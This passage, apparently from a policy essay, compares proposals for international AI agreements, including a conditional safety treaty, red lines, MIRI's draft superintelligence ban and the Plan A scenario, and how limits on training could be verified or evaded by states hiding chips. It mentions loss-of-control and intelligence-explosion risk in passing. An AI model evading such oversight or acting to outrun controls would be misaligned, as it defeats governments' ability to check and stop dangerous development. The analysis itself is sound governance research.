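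Participants would give up some secrecy and some freedom to improvise, but no technology. Regular exercises would test the plans. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when it had promised to. Mengesha considers a global agreement unrealistic for now and would start within one country, or between friendly countries such as the United States and Britain. Their procedures would only need to be compatible, so that others could join later.

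Mengesha concedes that nobody can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that imperfect coordination now is better than perfect coordination later, because institutions learn by practising. The historical evidence for this is mixed. The ozone treaty included a procedure for stricter cuts from the start, and its members tightened it step by step, but the ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors. An early arrangement on AI would probably need a procedure like the ozone treaty's.

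Mengesha acknowledges that companies might also file plans that they cannot or will not carry out. A published plan can even include conditions for weakening safeguards. Anthropic has said that it may lower some safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without them. Competitors who read this know what to expect, but it gives them little reason to be careful.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. The step is modest because neither government would have to limit anything yet.

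### A scientific panel on catastrophic risks

Some researchers want governments to appoint a permanent scientific panel on global catastrophic risks, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Its members would compare dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and volcanic eruptions. The UN's existing AI panel covers only the non-military risks of AI. Any UN member could take part, but it would have to contribute some money and give up some control over the official account of a danger. Governments would not promise to act on the findings, so no one would need to check compliance or penalise breaches.

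Critics point out that yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the climate panel published its first report in 1990. Nobody knows how high emissions would be without the panel. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a partial answer to these critics from the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity. That may be so, but a precondition can be in place for decades without progress following.

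The criticism is strongest where governments already understand a danger and disagree over who should pay. A panel could do more about supervolcanoes, which governments seem to neglect mainly because they haven't paid attention to them. On AI, a panel's usefulness would depend heavily on how precise the scientists can be. In the experiments where the danger threshold was unknown, an early warning helped only when it narrowed the uncertainty considerably, and nobody can yet say how much computing produces a dangerous model.

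### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, companies could go on developing the most capable models on condition that auditors were satisfied with the risk. The United States and China would have to be members. Ideally the rules would cover military models as well as commercial ones. They would work as follows:

1. The members' AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, set a compute threshold. This is an amount of computing used in training above which a model falls under the treaty. The institutes revise it as training methods improve.
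2. The institutes, or other public bodies, test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's defences against theft and its management of risk.
3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the risk stays below a stated level.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the member states make sure that development of the model pauses.

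Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing those customers use. Governments would track chip sales through customs and financial records, use satellites to look for undeclared data centres, and admit inspectors.

Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold. Other proposals they reviewed set it at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A poorly chosen threshold would do less damage in this treaty than in a ban, because here it only determines which models the auditors examine.

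The condition for a pause is less clear. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but would require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. For many models, the institutes will be unable to reach either conclusion. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. The treaty could stop nearly all frontier development if it required a pause in uncertain cases, but it might stop very little if it didn't.

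The researchers they cite disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to supply evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumes instead that governments will have to show that AI is dangerous. He suggests tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon.

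The institutes would also have to trust one another. Testing a model's internals may require security clearance, so each institute might be able to do it only for models from its own country. The American and British institutes have tested models together, including OpenAI's o1, but the US government would find it much harder to accept a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese military model had passed.

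Each state would enforce the treaty at home, and Scholefield and colleagues propose no penalty for a state that refuses to pause a model. They regard trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives. They review a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international body certifies that countries meet AI safety standards, and certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The ozone treaty used similar trade restrictions. But the United States and China, whose compliance matters most, are also best able to withstand such restrictions.

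### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, had more than 200 prominent signatories and the support of over 50 organisations. Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, was among the organisers. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They left negotiators to decide the specific limits, the methods of checking compliance and the penalties. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

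A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement is clearer than the red lines about what has to stop, but it does not specify who would measure the consensus, who would look for violations, or what would happen to a violator. Both texts are appeals, though the red lines call at least asks for a mechanism.

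The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train more powerful general ones, perhaps for decades.

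Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the United States and China to begin and nearly every other state to follow.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft article by article. An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would decide unanimously. A technical body would track chips, monitor permitted training and update the limits. A state would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand that the state surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence.

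Since the council also approves short-notice inspections, either founding member could apparently block an inspection of itself, much as permanent members of the Security Council can block action against themselves. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries use their own intelligence services to watch each other, and by letting a member with credible evidence act without the council's consent, though the council would review any use of force. The ultimate penalty between nuclear powers, however, would be a military strike that could start a war.

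MIRI's draft treaty has much tougher rules on leaving than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires twelve months' notice, during which the other members may make sure that the departing state keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. A state that left in order to build it would have strong reason not to cooperate.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a path between racing and a long ban. In its scenario, called "Plan A", the United States and China reach a deal by 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

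Both governments would control the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would publish their research methods, and every country would regulate its own developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two governments would set a shared limit on AI's abilities and raise it together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when models matched the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

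In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox present, Daniel Kokotajlo says one principle of the plan is that if the deal collapses, both sides should end up roughly where they started. The number of chips would keep growing during a slowdown, and he warns that a race resumed later could use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore calls for the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. In the scenario, some Chinese data centres are in Canada and some American ones are in Mongolia, where the rival can reach them.

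| Proposal | Who must join | What they give up | How others check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | At least the United States and China | Training that the institutes judge too dangerous | Audits, chip records, inspections | The state must pause the model; no penalty if it refuses |
| Red lines | All governments | Conduct still to be listed | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators |
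| Superintelligence statement | Not specified | Superintelligence, for now | Not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, then nearly all states | Training above 10²⁴ operations and some research | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence services | Sanctions, then possibly force |
| Plan A | The United States and China, later others | Secret research and a faster pace | Audits of nearly all AI chips | The rival can destroy new data centres |

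Rodriguez and Cox report that the project behind the scenario sees a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project also estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply about a 3–10% chance that governments reach such a deal and it still works a decade later.

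Friedman argues that a shared danger does not determine who gains from a bargain. Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up, but Washington would find those concessions the hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Both governments may prefer a deal to a race but disagree on its terms, and verification cannot resolve that disagreement.

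The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly complains that the plan has detailed arrangements for watching and destroying data centres, but no procedure for deciding what the rules should forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. Few governments would make much of their economy vulnerable to a rival if disputes over the rules were settled this way.

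One of the plan's authors replies that transparency would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise, and invites critics to suggest a better procedure. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. But the two countries were fighting a common enemy whose armies both could see. The LessWrong critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another to learn that AI was becoming dangerous.

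Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies before it has a deal with China, and then invite China to match it. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American work, so an American slowdown would slow China too.

### Checking a limit on training

To check a limit on AI training, a government has to know what its rival's declared data centres are doing and whether the rival has any others. Both tasks are easier because training needs chips as well as software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and match the numbers to data centres. The largest sites use as much electricity as a power station produces and are hard to hide from satellites.

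Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to tell training from inference (running a finished model). Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, so MIRI's technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips.

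*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) names two obstacles to verification. An inspector with enough access to be certain of compliance may also be able to steal secrets, and a state can hardly prove that it has no hidden data centre. To reduce the risk of theft, MIRI's draft would have inspectors examine data on site under supervision. The search for hidden sites would rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, which could reduce the doubt but not remove it.

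The threat from a hidden site depends on its size. MIRI's draft would allow up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. In 2025 such a cluster cost about $500,000. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the cluster needs about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. One cluster of this size therefore poses little threat to the limit.

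A state that hides a small share of a large stock is a far greater threat. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and one state hid the remaining 1.5%, or 150,000, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in under four hours at the same speed. Even that detection rate would be far too low to guarantee that MIRI's limit was kept.

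Plan A can tolerate more cheating because the monitored projects keep advancing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project's model estimates that a secret programme with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. If that estimate is too optimistic, the deal could fail without warning.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years. A developer could then train it on the 16-chip cluster in about two weeks and stay below the threshold for monitoring.

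MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, restricts research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so investigators could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a researcher can work on an idea anywhere, and checks on people are more intrusive than checks on buildings. A limit on training also misses gains from giving a finished model more computing power while it runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could weaken their agreement if governments delay.

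Much of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology should take one to two years to develop, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. Friedman replies that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track. Governments could fund the research needed to develop this equipment before they agree on any limit.

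### A new Charter for the United Nations

In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (2020), Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff propose a reformed UN General Assembly that could pass binding laws on matters such as security and the global environment, with votes weighted by population and economic size. An Executive Council of 24 members, none with a veto, would replace the Security Council. International courts would have compulsory jurisdiction, and a standing international force would back their decisions.

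Every UN member would give up some sovereignty, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would lose the most. In return, a violator could no longer block action against itself, a power that the Baruch Plan tried to remove for atomic weapons. This proposal comes closest to giving states the equivalent of a tax office. But it would still need inspectors for each technology, because a world court could not rule on a data centre, for example, until someone had found it.

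The present UN Charter is an obstacle to reform because it is hard to amend. Two-thirds of the members, or 129 of 193 countries, must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of the five can therefore keep its veto by refusing to ratify. Members have amended the Charter only three times, mainly to enlarge councils. The founders expected members to consider a general review after ten years, but no review conference has taken place.

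Reformers answer that the Charter came out of a catastrophe and that governments may accept later what they reject now. This is plausible, but in saying so they concede the forecast that governments act only after a disaster. Their answer also offers little protection against the first disaster, which may matter most.

Bess describes four stages of shared governance leading to a world government by about 2150. The European Union shows how a gradual transfer of power can work. Six countries began by pooling control of coal and steel in the 1950s, and many of the union's members now share a currency and a court. Each step gave governments experience of sharing power before they agreed to the next, and governments that broke the rules could be taken to court or fined. But Britain was still free to leave, and any great power could likewise leave a world government that was unable to stop it by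 force. Bess's timetable is also too long to help with a technology that may become dangerous within a few years.

### Sovereignty, concentrated power and speed

Governments give up some sovereignty in any treaty, normally by choice, but MIRI's draft would also permit force against states that never joined. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and two governments cannot change that rule for everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, and MIRI adds that frightened states may attack with or without a treaty. An agreement could at least make them try other measures first. That argument is reasonable if the danger is as large and as visible as MIRI believes, but a government that doubts the danger will see the treaty as permission for two great powers to bomb its computers.

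Plan A would leave each country in charge of its own companies, which reduces the loss of sovereignty but doesn't eliminate it. Friedman suggests that China's leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. He also objects that the plan treats Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain as minor complications, when they would demand security guarantees or a share of the profits.

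These agreements could also concentrate power. MIRI's council would begin with two governments, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A's monitoring equipment could give governments physical access to almost everything people ask an AI. The scenario includes privacy rules, but its safeguards against governments dropping them are much weaker than those against secret chips.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. The author who defended Plan A says it would spread advanced AI among more companies and countries, and would still work if more AI use stayed private. Both replies compare a treaty with an uncontrolled race, so they are less persuasive when the alternative is a narrower agreement that limits training but not ordinary use. Such an agreement would, however, be easier to evade.

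Another way to spread control is to give other countries a say. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the UN and argues that export controls have reduced the room for cooperation. Most of the contributors work at Chinese institutions, though one of the two leaders was a Cambridge researcher. A UN system would have wider legitimacy than a council of two. But more members would have to agree on each change, and the American government rejects global governance of AI altogether.

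The hardest objection to answer may be that treaties take too long. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Governments have been working on the pandemic agreement for five years, and it is still not in force. At that pace, a treaty begun in January 2027 would not take effect before 2032. Smaller groups can move faster, as Reagan and Gorbachev did when they signed the missile treaty two years after meeting in Geneva. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change key limits for up to 30 days without waiting for the council.

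An agreement can also hold development back for too long. Astral Codex Ten expects a deal to become harder to maintain as chips improve, hidden projects advance and governments change, so it wants the pause to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues would accept a much longer halt because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. If both are right, governments may have to choose between lifting a limit before that research is finished and keeping one they can no longer verify.

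MIRI suggests working towards its treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that inspectors can check. The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit the second stage, but it does not yet require either government to announce a training run.
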